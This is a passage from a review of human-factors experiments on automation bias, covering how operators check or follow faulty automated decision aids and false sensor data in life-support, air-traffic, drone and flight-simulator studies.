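Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that records this directly. It simulates a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something breaks. An alarm then sounds, and the operator must find the cause, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. Meanwhile, the operator must log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute.

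Tank levels, flows and history graphs are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Simple faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings and two test interventions in the system. The checking score is the share of these steps that the operator completes between the alarm and the first repair order.

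This standard for checking largely answers Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from a missed fault, because it doesn't depend on whether the operator caught the error. The standard doesn't show that a complete check was worth the time, but the experimenters had told everyone to check each diagnosis, so the score at least measures how far people followed that instruction.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The experimenters said the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. It gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

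Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard. The proportion who followed the aid was 43% when it gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it also listed actions and 36% when it also carried them out, but these differences were not significant. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment on military command decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific best decision. All three life-support aids gave the same specific diagnosis, which may be why similar proportions of students followed them.

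When the aids gave correct advice, people using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for people without them, and they did it faster.

People kept checking as the aid's correct diagnoses accumulated. They completed about 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this did not fall significantly over two hours. They gave up only extra readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning the job than complacency. Checking was less complete for difficult faults, falling from 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest to 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, people whose aid carried out the repairs tended to skip the test interventions.

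### Opening every reading and still following the advice

Eighteen of 42 people followed a wrong diagnosis, even though the checking score was 93.5%. According to the click logs, seven of the 18 had skipped at least one reading needed to expose the error. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings but still ordered the wrong repair.

The logs show that when the diagnosis was wrong, the people who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as on any other fault. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the second group kept checking the readings but no longer took in what they showed. They call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at.

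They consider other explanations less likely. If people had seen the contradiction and decided to trust the aid, the conflict should have slowed them down. Poor understanding is also unlikely, because the participants were well trained, the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis, and the unaided group succeeded. But the timing evidence is weaker than it looks. A person who notices a strange reading will spend longer on it, so the extra time may be a result of catching the error rather than the reason for it.

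A second experiment tested the idea with 88 students, who used the aid that also carried out the repair. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as the students had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and they answered questions about the readings they had just opened.

Eleven of the 88 participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fifth person remembered all the contradictory readings but could give no clear reason for following the aid. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the necessary readings.

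This is better evidence that people can check without taking in the result, but it comes from four people and depends on their memory. Those three may have misread the flow because they expected a standard value, or read it correctly and then misremembered it once they had accepted the diagnosis. People also remember a contradiction more easily if they noticed it. Still, the answers make it unlikely that most of these people consciously weighed the readings against the aid and chose the aid.

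Across both experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every reading they needed. Requiring operators to open all the relevant readings before confirming would therefore have helped at most 13 of them. Skitka's "Verify" prompt may also have failed because it can make people look at a gauge without comparing it with anything. Requiring operators to predict a reading before opening it might work better, because they would be more likely to notice a mismatch, but neither experiment tried this.

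### Trust and checking after success and failure

The second experiment also varied people's experience with the aid before the final wrong diagnosis. They had seen either five or 20 correct diagnoses, and half of each group had also seen a wrong one at the start.

| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct, no earlier error | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct, no earlier error | 3 of 22 |
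| 5 correct after an early error | 0 of 22 |
| 20 correct after an early error | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which showing people failures during practice had a similar benefit.

The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people to become more careless after a longer run. This is a weak test of what happens in actual use, because twenty correct diagnoses took about two hours, while an operator may see thousands over several years.

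People rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. In the group that saw no early error, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. An error at the start caused a sharp drop in trust, which recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. When the aid failed again at the end, trust fell by less than it had the first time.

Of the people who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had encountered an early error completed 97.4% of the necessary checking steps, against 92.0% for the others. The gap persisted for the whole session, so people went on checking carefully after their trust had recovered. This was useful because they could benefit from the aid without taking each diagnosis on faith. It also means a trust questionnaire would have been a poor way to find out who was checking.

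The proportion of people who follow an aid's first wrong diagnosis varies widely between studies. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same 88 students, reports a range of 20% to 75% in the group's previous experiments, all of which used a similar life-support task and similar participants. No single figure from this work is therefore a safe estimate of how often operators in general will follow bad advice.

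### Wrong advice and missing advice

In Skitka's experiment, people followed 65% of the wrong instructions but missed only 41% of the events the aid did not announce. The two figures come from different events, so they don't show whether wrong advice is more dangerous than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of failure more directly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Their participants controlled a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, it either disappeared or gave wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

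Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. When the aid disappeared, people took longer to reach a diagnosis and became somewhat less accurate. The researchers saw a problem in earlier comparisons, where participants could have learned to expect one kind of error. Neither group could have done so here, because this was the first failure each had experienced.

A likely reason is that people who notice that advice is missing know they must work out the answer themselves, while people given wrong advice have no obvious reason to look for another answer. This would not apply when people cannot tell that advice is missing, as in Skitka's task, where an aid that had missed an event looked the same as one with nothing to report.

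Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when it is less confident. When sensor data are faulty, this would help only if the aid had some sign that its inputs were bad.

### False alarms, misses and abandoned aids

Operators can also lose the benefit of an aid by trusting it too little. With warning systems, the effect depends on whether the errors are false alarms or misses. In Meyer's terms, false alarms should reduce compliance, because people respond more slowly or not at all to an alarm that is usually wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, because people stop assuming that silence means all is well and check for themselves.

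Experiments support only part of this division. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance, while one prone to false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. Wickens and colleagues also describe false alarms as the more harmful error in research on alerting systems.

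One reason may be that false alarms are easier to notice. Each one interrupts the operator, who then looks and finds nothing wrong. A miss goes unnoticed unless the operator happens to check at the right time. So when two alarm systems make equally many errors, the one with more false alarms can seem less reliable, even if the other's errors are more serious.

Whether lower compliance does harm depends on the consequences of ignoring a true warning and of obeying a false one. A flight crew that ignores a true terrain warning may hit a mountain, so even a long series of false warnings would not justify waiting to see whether the next one is true.

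Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues studied disuse, the neglect of an aid that would have helped, in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Students decided whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust in the aid and use of it, even when this was unwarranted.

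A person might come to reject an aid that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, they err independently, and each question has only two possible answers. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with only the aid right in 18% and only the person right in 8%. A person who gets no feedback and feels sure of each answer will count all 26% as errors by the aid, and conclude that it is right only 74% of the time. Feedback would correct this count, but it would also draw attention to the 8% of cases in which the person was right and the aid was wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an aid's failures on tasks people can easily do themselves are especially damaging to trust.

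The same arithmetic applies when operators check an aid against their own judgement instead of another instrument. Disagreeing with the aid is a weak reason to reject it, especially if the operator is less accurate than the aid on that kind of problem.

### Frequent failures, student volunteers and true readings

The aids fail far more often in these experiments than in real use. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and the first wrong diagnosis in the life-support task came after 18 correct ones. Frequent failures should keep people alert, so they would make fewer errors in the laboratory than in real use. But a student who orders the wrong repair harms nobody, and an operator with more at stake may take more care. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

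Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of working with automation usually develop over months or years, and that they had to compress them into a few hours. They regard engineering students as fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. But a student with several hours of training has little of the feel for a process that Bainbridge described, and may accept a reading that an experienced operator would find odd. An experienced operator, however, may have seen the aid be right so often that checking it seems pointless. The engine-fire study avoided this problem by using airline pilots, but it had only 12 crews.

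The most important difference between these experiments and cases of faulty sensor data is that the experiments used true readings. Skitka told participants that the gauges were always accurate, so they could check the aid by reading a gauge and trusting it. In the life-support task, a defective sensor was one of the possible faults, but participants could always find the correct diagnosis from the displays. If an operator's display and aid share a faulty sensor, the operator could read the display attentively and still find no contradiction.

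## Laboratory experiments in which the sensor data are false

In a smaller group of experiments, the sensor data are false but some other evidence is true. Participants can still catch the error, but they first have to work out which information on the screen to believe.

### Noticing, locating and acting

Dealing with false data involves three separate tasks. Suppose the level gauge on the water tank freezes at 1.50 metres while the flow meters show more water entering than leaving. *Noticing* means realising that these readings conflict. *Locating* means working out that the level gauge is wrong and the flow meters are right. *Acting* means doing something safe, such as closing the inlet.

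Noticing a conflict between instruments, explaining it and responding to it are separate tasks, and an operator can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, an operator who cannot explain the conflict can still close the inlet, which prevents an overflow whichever instrument is wrong. Another operator may find the faulty gauge but run out of time to choose a good response.

In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied the point where people first become concerned that events may be taking a bad turn. Earlier accounts held that people notice a problem when discrepancies build up past a threshold. The real incidents reviewed in the paper did not fit this, partly because the cues were subtle and depended on context. For example, a flat level trace is a cue only to someone who knows that the inlet is open. Signal detection theory describes the judgement well once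 an operator is comparing the right two readings, but it doesn't explain how the operator comes to compare them.

### A true backup that people did not use

In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005), 181 psychology students ran a simulated juice factory. They chose how much liquid to pour from two input tanks into a mixing tank, and had to make 150 gallons without overheating the mixture. The screen showed every temperature twice, once as a colour between deep blue (cold) and deep red (hot) and once as a needle on a gauge. Each student practised with only the colours or only the gauges, then ran the factory for three rounds with both.

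For some groups, either the colours or the gauges began showing both input tanks as cool about halfway through each round, whatever their real temperature. The other display stayed accurate. The experimenters had told everyone that the two displays gave the same information, and that anyone having trouble with one should switch to the other. The table gives the share of students who completed each round.

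| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with colours, colours failed | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Practised with gauges, gauges failed | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Practised with colours, gauges failed | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Practised with gauges, colours failed | 70% | 67% | 70% |

When nothing failed, 66% of students completed the first round, so the task was already fairly hard. A false display greatly harmed the performance of people who had practised with it, even though the true values were on the same screen, but had no detectable effect on people who had practised with the other display.

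The students had two clues. First, the colours and gauges disagreed, which showed that something was wrong but not which display was wrong. Second, pouring in supposedly cool liquid made the mixture hotter, which cannot happen if the readings are right. A student watching the colours could have concluded from this that the colours were false. This is the same kind of reasoning as the flow balance on the water tank, and the students could apply it each time they poured after the failure.

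Youmans and Ohlsson conclude that people adapted by changing their rule for how much to pour rather than by shifting their attention to the other display. An operator can learn from a bad result that something has gone wrong but not what, and these students could easily have blamed their own pouring. Having a backup instrument in view was not enough to make people use it, but the completion rates do not show whether they failed to notice the conflict or noticed it and misread it.

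### Displays that show what the process must obey

Operators could get the clue about the mixture only by working it out. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen introduced in 1992, aims to show on the screen the physical relations that a process must obey, as well as the individual readings. For the water tank, an ecological display might draw the inflow and outflow as two bars, with a line between them whose slope shows how fast the level should be rising. A level that stayed flat beside a steep line would look wrong at a glance.

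The designer decides what to draw by mapping the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For example, avoiding an overflow depends on the balance of water in the tank, the balance depends on the two flows, and the flows depend on particular valves and pumps. Designers call these connections means-ends links. An operator can follow them down to see how the system achieves something, or up to see why a part matters.

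Researchers have disagreed about whether such a display helps operators notice a failed sensor. Its defenders expect operators to spot a false reading because it breaks a relation visible on the display. But the display draws its picture from the same sensors, and a clear picture of a false state may be more convincing than a row of numbers. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) note in *Ecological interface design* a common worry that operators will keep trusting the picture when the data behind it are unreliable.

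According to Bijsterbosch's master's thesis, *Ecological Interface Design* (2015), control engineers would rather have a computer find bad sensors through analytical redundancy because people may overlook them. Defenders of ecological displays reply that a computer's reference model covers only the kinds of event its designers anticipated.

The tank example suggests that both sides can be right, depending on where the numbers come from. Suppose 0.30 cubic metres of water enters each minute, 0.20 leaves, and the level gauge freezes. If each pipe has its own meter, the display shows a net inflow beside a constant level, and the readings clearly conflict. If the plant has no inflow meter and the display calculates the inflow from the outflow and the change in level, it shows an inflow of 0.20, which is consistent with the other readings even though the tank is filling.

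*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) reports experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant that compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of the plant. The ecological display appeared to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied the values it needed. When it had to derive those values from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant, it still helped people detect and reason about faults, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better.

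Reising and Sanderson (2004), as described by Bijsterbosch, reported a similar comparison. Participants made the best diagnoses with the ecological display when the plant had full instrumentation. With the minimum set of sensors, the display had no advantage over the conventional diagram. A plant that buys the display without the extra sensors may therefore benefit little from it.

In an experiment by Burns (2000), which used a simulated coal-fired power station with 402 variables, different displays also worked best for noticing faults and for locating them. According to Borst and colleagues, people detected sensor faults fastest with a display that did little to bring related information together. The most integrated display gave the fastest and most accurate diagnoses. It contained no more data than the others but showed how the data were related.

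St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, tested the worry about false pictures more directly. They gradually increased the noise in selected sensors of DURESS III, a simulated heating and flow process. The comparison display gave each sensor its own readout, a design that St-Cyr (2006), in *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*, calls "single-sensor single-indicator". People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise, and swung back and forth around them less often and for shorter periods.

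This is good evidence that noise does not make an ecological display worse than separate readouts. But the experiment measured how well people controlled the process, not whether they recognised the bad sensors. The result is also weak evidence about offsets and frozen values, which are harder to see than noise.

### An aircraft reported in the wrong place

Borst and colleagues studied how people judge advice rather than how they control a process. Sixteen students and staff from the aerospace faculty at Delft University of Technology supervised simulated air traffic. They knew the display from earlier courses and experiments, but none had worked as a professional controller. They had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart and get each one to its exit point. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so participants could not separate them by sending one higher.

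The participants had an ordinary radar screen. When they selected an aircraft, a round diagram called the solution space diagram opened around it. The direction of an arrow in the diagram shows the aircraft's heading, and the arrow's length shows its speed. Two circles mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. Each nearby aircraft rules out a triangular area. If the tip of the arrow lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft will eventually come too close. Clear areas contain safe combinations of heading and speed.

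The triangles come from simple geometry. Subtract the other aircraft's velocity from that of the selected one, and the result shows how the selected aircraft moves relative to the other. If this relative motion points anywhere into a five-mile circle around the other aircraft, they are on course to come too close. The dangerous directions therefore form a wedge with an angle of

2 × arcsin(5 / distance in miles).

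The wedge is wider when the other aircraft is closer, about 29 degrees at 20 miles and 11 degrees at 50. The software then shifts the wedge by the other aircraft's velocity, so that a controller can compare it with actual speeds. The shifted wedge keeps its width and still opens towards the other aircraft.

In the experiment, the aircraft positions on the screen came from radar, but the triangles came from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. In half of the scored runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. Borst and colleagues chose this figure because several field studies had found errors that large, although other studies had found ADS-B accurate enough for keeping aircraft apart. A jet at cruising speed covers about eight nautical miles a minute, so a position report 56 seconds late would produce the same error.

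The false position moved one triangle in the diagram, leaving a gap that did not really exist. The computer then advised steering another aircraft into the gap, towards a real conflict. Participants could not detect the error by comparing the advice with the diagram, because both relied on the same false position. They had to compare the diagram with the radar screen and see that one triangle did not point at its aircraft.

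The size of this clue depended on the aircraft's distance and the direction of the error. An error of 7.5 miles across the line of sight turns the triangle by about 21 degrees at 20 miles and by about 9 degrees at 50 miles. Borst and colleagues considered the error impossible to see beyond 50 miles. An error along the line of sight changes the triangle's width without turning it, for example from 29 to 21 degrees if an aircraft 20 miles away appears 7.5 miles farther off.

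### How the links helped people name the aircraft

In heavy traffic the triangles overlap, and it is hard to tell which aircraft causes which triangle. Eight participants therefore had a display with explicit links. Moving the mouse over an aircraft lit up its triangle, and clicking on a triangle lit up its aircraft. The other eight had to match them by eye. The links made it much easier to check whether a triangle pointed at the right aircraft, though they added no data.

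Each participant completed four scored runs, with simple or complex traffic and with or without the false position. Every run included four pieces of advice, and the participant had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one before the computer carried it out. The simulation ran at three times real speed. In the runs with a false position, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong.

Participants thought aloud as they worked. Borst and colleagues counted a fault as diagnosed only if the participant named the right aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the true one. In complex traffic, participants with links diagnosed the fault significantly more often (p = 0.046), but in simple traffic the difference was not significant. Bijsterbosch, whose thesis covers the same experiment, required only that participants find the right aircraft and reported a significant difference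 in both kinds of traffic (p = 0.027 and 0.022).

These p-values are modest evidence because each group had eight people and there were many measures to compare. Participants' comments support the same conclusion, however. Bijsterbosch reports that participants in both groups could tell that something was wrong, but those with links were better at identifying the aircraft. One would expect this if the links mainly helped participants locate the fault.

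Some people noticed a problem but misjudged what kind of error it was. They thought the reported position was off to one side, which would make the triangle too wide or too narrow. They therefore considered the advice mostly right, leaving only a bit too much or too little room, so they accepted it and then adjusted the course. They had to make further corrections soon afterwards because they had not found the real fault.

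### Why people accepted advice they could have rejected

Better diagnosis did not lead to reliably better decisions about the advice. The table shows how often people accepted wrong advice in Bijsterbosch's data.

| | Simple traffic | Complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Without links | 17 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| With links | 13 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The participants accepted 67 of the 96 pieces of wrong advice, or 70%. The group with links accepted fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

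These figures do not mean that the advice fooled people 70% of the time, because participants could accept wrong advice and then overrule it. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after accepting or rejecting advice for it. Ten of the 16 participants tried to take manual control of as many aircraft as possible. They often clicked "accept", which was above "reject" on the screen, and then steered the aircraft their own way. In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, following a wrong instruction was itself the mistake.

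The number of times aircraft came too close would be a better measure of safe action. Bijsterbosch found fewer such cases in the group with links, but this difference was not significant either. The software also limited what people could do with a correct diagnosis. Some wanted to solve a conflict by moving the other aircraft, but they could do so only if it had also received advice. Others could not find a good alternative in time.

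How people used the links may matter more than whether they had them. The quickest method was to click on the triangles next to the course the computer recommended and see which aircraft lit up. The experimenters deliberately did not teach this method, and only three of the eight people with links discovered it. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice. Teaching the method might help, but perhaps these two were more careful than the rest and would have done well anyway. One person without links also rejected nearly all the wrong advice.

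Participants also rejected 17 of the 128 correct pieces of advice they received in runs without a false position. Bijsterbosch suggests that some participants, especially those who met a false position in their first runs, became wary of the computer and stayed wary when its data were sound. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has low temporal specificity. Wariness does not explain all the rejections, however. Some participants wanted a larger safety margin, and others steered almost exactly as the rejected advice had recommended.

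Borst and colleagues expected the links to make checking quicker, but in simple traffic with a false position, people with links opened more diagrams and took longer to respond. The researchers suggest that a display showing every safe option makes people more likely to disagree with any single recommendation. That helps them reject wrong advice, but it also leads them to spend longer on correct advice and reject some of it.

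The participants were also better prepared for a fault than most operators would be. They knew that position errors could occur, had seen two in training, and received wrong advice six times out of 16. In addition, the radar was always right. If a fault had affected the radar and the broadcast positions in the same way, the triangles would have pointed at the aircraft on the screen, and the links would have made the wrong positions look correct.

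### Checking a drone's position by looking out of it

A drone's camera shows the ground below it even when the navigation system reports the wrong position, so it gives the operator separate evidence of where the drone is. In one experiment, 36 people used this evidence to look for GPS spoofing. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) and *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) both draw on this experiment.

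Each participant supervised three drones in one 18-minute mission and six in another. They had to steer the drones around hazard zones and count road intersections in the camera picture at each target. Occasional messages warned that an attacker might have taken over a particular drone, and about half of these warnings were false alarms. A hacked drone turned at least 30 degrees off its course. The map showed the position the drone reported, and the camera showed the ground at its true position. If the two did not match, the participant was supposed to override the drone and send it home.

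The participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms, without special training in how to compare the two views. When they judged that a drone was under attack, they were right about 85% of the time. If only one warning in 100 were real and people judged equally well, that figure would fall to about 5%.

The experiment measured whether participants could confirm or dismiss a suspicion. It did not test whether they would notice a problem themselves, because a warning alerted them and told them which drone to look at. Acting was also easy because each verdict had one correct response, which was not the case in air traffic.

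Elfar and colleagues analysed which features people used in 641 position checks.

| Feature compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes of terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Buildings and other landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Roads had the lowest error rate, but the gap of about five percentage points is small for this number of checks and could be due to chance. People also chose the features themselves, so they may have used roads where the comparison was easy anyway. Zhu and colleagues found that people used two main strategies to work through a check, with no significant difference in how often each strategy led to the right answer.

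Checking did not seem to harm the main task. People's accuracy at counting intersections had almost no correlation with the time they spent on position checks (0.02) or the number of checks they got right (−0.02). However, every mission included warnings, so there was no group without checks for comparison, and these correlations would not reveal harm that affected everyone equally. Two other results suggest that attention was limited. People who spent longer counting intersections got fewer checks right (correlation −0.28). With six drones instead of three, people let the drones take about three times as much damage from hazard zones, though their checks were no less accurate.

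Longer checks were also less accurate (−0.38). Ambiguous scenes probably take longer to judge and produce more errors, so this result does not show that operators should hurry.

Elfar and colleagues then tried to make the scenes less ambiguous. If an attacker diverts a drone from one grid of streets to a similar one, the camera picture will seem to match the map. The researchers asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of places looked, and used the ratings to train a model that predicts how likely an operator is to judge a pair correctly. A planning program then chose routes, and times for the operator to check, so that a diverted drone would probably be over ground that looked different from the planned location.

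They also tested whether people could see the benefit. Participants looked at a picture of the target and two pictures of places where a diverted drone might end up, one from the shortest route and one from the planned route. Those with enough time tended to say the place on the planned route was harder to confuse with the target. Those under tight time limits showed no clear preference, and said afterwards that they had not had time to look at both pictures.

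## Simulator studies with pilots

Unlike the drone operators, who had time to study a map before deciding, an airline pilot who hears a collision alert has a few seconds to respond and must obey it before investigating. In a flight simulator, researchers can give professional pilots false alerts without endangering anyone.

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. The pilots faced collision alerts with no other aircraft nearby, a terrain warning during a normal landing, and a guidance signal that led to the far end of the runway. Each pilot flew alone on gaming computers with generic controls, after one practice flight. The experimenter pressed buttons on request and relayed air traffic control messages but gave no advice.

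| | Collision alerts | Terrain warning | Landing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 29 of 30 followed the instructions | 20 of 30 broke off the landing | 26 of 30 broke off the landing |
| After repetition | 26 turned the system down or off | 1 of the 20 broke off again | 3 of the 26 broke off again |
| Switched off or abandoned the system | 11 | 12 | 11 |

### False collision alerts

An airliner's collision avoidance system exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will come too close. It first announces the traffic. If the other aircraft keeps approaching, the system tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed. Pilots can set it to announce traffic without giving instructions, or put it on standby, which stops both.

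Smith and colleagues tried to trigger ten alerts on each flight. Pilots who chose the announcement-only setting did so after an average of 4.5 instructions. Of the 30 pilots, 11 ended the flight on standby, 15 on announcements only and four on the full setting. Three of those four thought the alerts were false but considered it too risky to turn the system down. The fourth did not know the simulator offered the option.

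Most pilots recognised that the alerts were false. The intruding aircraft moved strangely, air traffic control could not see them, and some pilots said they received one such instruction a year at most. Yet the pilots obeyed almost every instruction until they changed the system's setting. Unlike people in laboratory experiments, they were not allowed to ignore an alert they distrusted, so their distrust showed in how they set the system rather than in their responses to each instruction.

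### A false terrain warning

The terrain warning to pull up sounded about 500 feet above the ground. The standard response is to abandon the landing and climb steeply, but a pilot below 1,000 feet who is certain of the aircraft's position may continue. The 20 pilots who climbed away said they did so automatically because that was the procedure. Most began the climb within 100 feet of descent after the alarm, which takes about nine seconds at a normal rate.

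Of the ten who landed, seven had recognised the warning as false, and five of those said the good weather had allowed them to disregard it. On the second approach, 11 of the remaining 20 pilots switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding and one climbed away again. That pilot switched it off before the third approach. (The paper's table of interview answers implies that 18 pilots switched it off, rather than 12.)

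### A landing signal in the wrong place

The instrument landing system gives pilots a radio path down to the runway, usually at three degrees. In the simulator, this path ended 2.05 kilometres beyond the proper touchdown point, so an aircraft that followed it was a constant 352 feet too high. No alarm sounded, and the rate of descent was normal.

Pilots could detect the false path by comparing their height with their distance from the runway. On a three-degree path, the correct height is about 318 feet for every nautical mile to touchdown. At five miles the aircraft should be at about 1,590 feet, but the false path put it at 1,940. The same 350-foot error is 11% of the correct height at ten miles and 55% at two, so it becomes easier to see as pilots have less time to act. Pilots could also check the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white on the correct path and four white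 when the aircraft is too high. These lights are visible only once the aircraft is out of cloud.

The 26 pilots who broke off the first approach did so at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. Eight of them had located the fault, and they then used the landing system's left-right guidance and ignored only its vertical guidance. Another 11 abandoned the landing system for satellite or radar guidance because they could not tell exactly what was wrong. All the pilots landed safely, so noticing the problem was enough when another kind of approach was available.

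### When switching a warning off makes sense

Repeated false alerts make the next alert less likely to be real, but they do not make a real conflict less likely. Suppose a pilot receives one genuine collision-avoidance instruction in 700 hours of flying, or one per 1,400 half-hour flights. On a flight with ten false instructions, the chance that any particular instruction is real is about one in 14,000. The chance that the pilot will need the system on that flight is still one in 1,400, and may be higher if false instructions have sent the aircraft into other traffic.

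Switching off a system is easiest to defend when the pilot has another way to see the danger and will soon be out of it. The terrain warning met both conditions, because the ground was mostly flat, the weather was good and the aircraft was about to land. In cloud among mountains, a pilot's certainty about position would be a poor substitute for the warning, since the system exists partly to protect pilots who are mistakenly sure of where they are.

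The case for switching off is weaker with collision alerts, because the system protects against traffic that both the pilot and the controller have missed. But obeying every false instruction is also dangerous, since sudden climbs can injure people in the cabin and set off alerts in other aircraft. The announcement-only setting is a reasonable compromise, because it stops the false commands but still tells the pilot about traffic.

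None of the scenarios included a genuine conflict or risk of hitting the ground, so the pilots who switched a system off never needed it. The study therefore measured how readily pilots switch off a protective system, but not how much harm results from doing so.

### Faults with and without an alarm

In *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes*, Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues (2023) gave eight airline crews several kinds of false information during one simulated flight. Each crew had the usual two pilots and flew a Boeing 737 from Lyon to Bergamo without knowing the purpose of the session.

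Two of the five faults came with an alarm and an established procedure, and every crew handled both correctly. In one, the satellite position drifted by about 100 metres a minute until the navigation system reported that it was no longer accurate enough for the approach. The other was a false terrain warning with the runway in sight, which also happens on real flights near satellite interference.

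Two more faults reached the crews through a controller, who reported the aircraft 500 feet below the height that all three of its altimeters showed, and a text message, which gave a weight almost five tonnes too low. The crews had no complete procedure for either, and their responses varied.

The last fault triggered no alarm or message. During the descent, the fuel reading rose by 200 kilograms a minute until each wing tank showed 400 kilograms too much. An airliner cannot gain fuel in flight, so comparing the reading with an earlier one would have exposed the error. The crews did not clearly identify the problem. They had a checklist for fuel that falls too fast, which may mean a leak, but no procedure for fuel that rises.

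Eight crews are too few for firm conclusions, and the faults differed in more than whether they triggered an alarm. The false fuel reading appeared during a busy descent and did no immediate harm, so the crews had little reason to look at it. But the displaced landing signal also triggered no alarm, and most pilots noticed it only near the runway. Pilots' success with faults that trigger alarms is therefore a poor guide to how they will handle silent ones.

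### A warning that does not name the instrument

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested whether warning pilots beforehand helps. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand, using a radio beacon. A needle in the cockpit points towards the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes it. The approach required a turn 3.8 miles before the beacon, so the needle should not have swung at all. For one group, it swung eight miles before the beacon, as if the aircraft had already passed it.

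Each pilot flew once with a warning and once without. In the warning, the air traffic controller said a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems and then forbade further radio contact. The table shows how many pilots turned at the wrong point.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Needle swung falsely | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Needle worked properly | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

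The false needle led to significantly more wrong turns overall (p = 0.04), although that test treated each pilot's two flights as if different people had flown them. The effect of the warning was not significant in either group. If the rates in the table were accurate, about half of such warnings would have to be true for the warning to prevent more errors than it caused. These numbers are too small to base a policy on, but they show how a vague warning could do harm when attacks are rare.

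The false warning also drew pilots' eyes away from the instruments they needed to fly the aircraft. Without a warning or a fault, pilots spent about 60% of their measured viewing time on speed, height and attitude. With a false warning, this fell to 39%, and their average workload rating rose from 24 to 37 out of 100. Pilots said afterwards that they had wanted to know which components the attack had affected. The warnings in the drone experiment were more specific, because they named the drone.

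By chance, the pilots who saw the false needle were far more experienced, averaging about 6,060 flight hours against 950 in the other group. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to explain their errors.

### Showing pilots how confident an aid is

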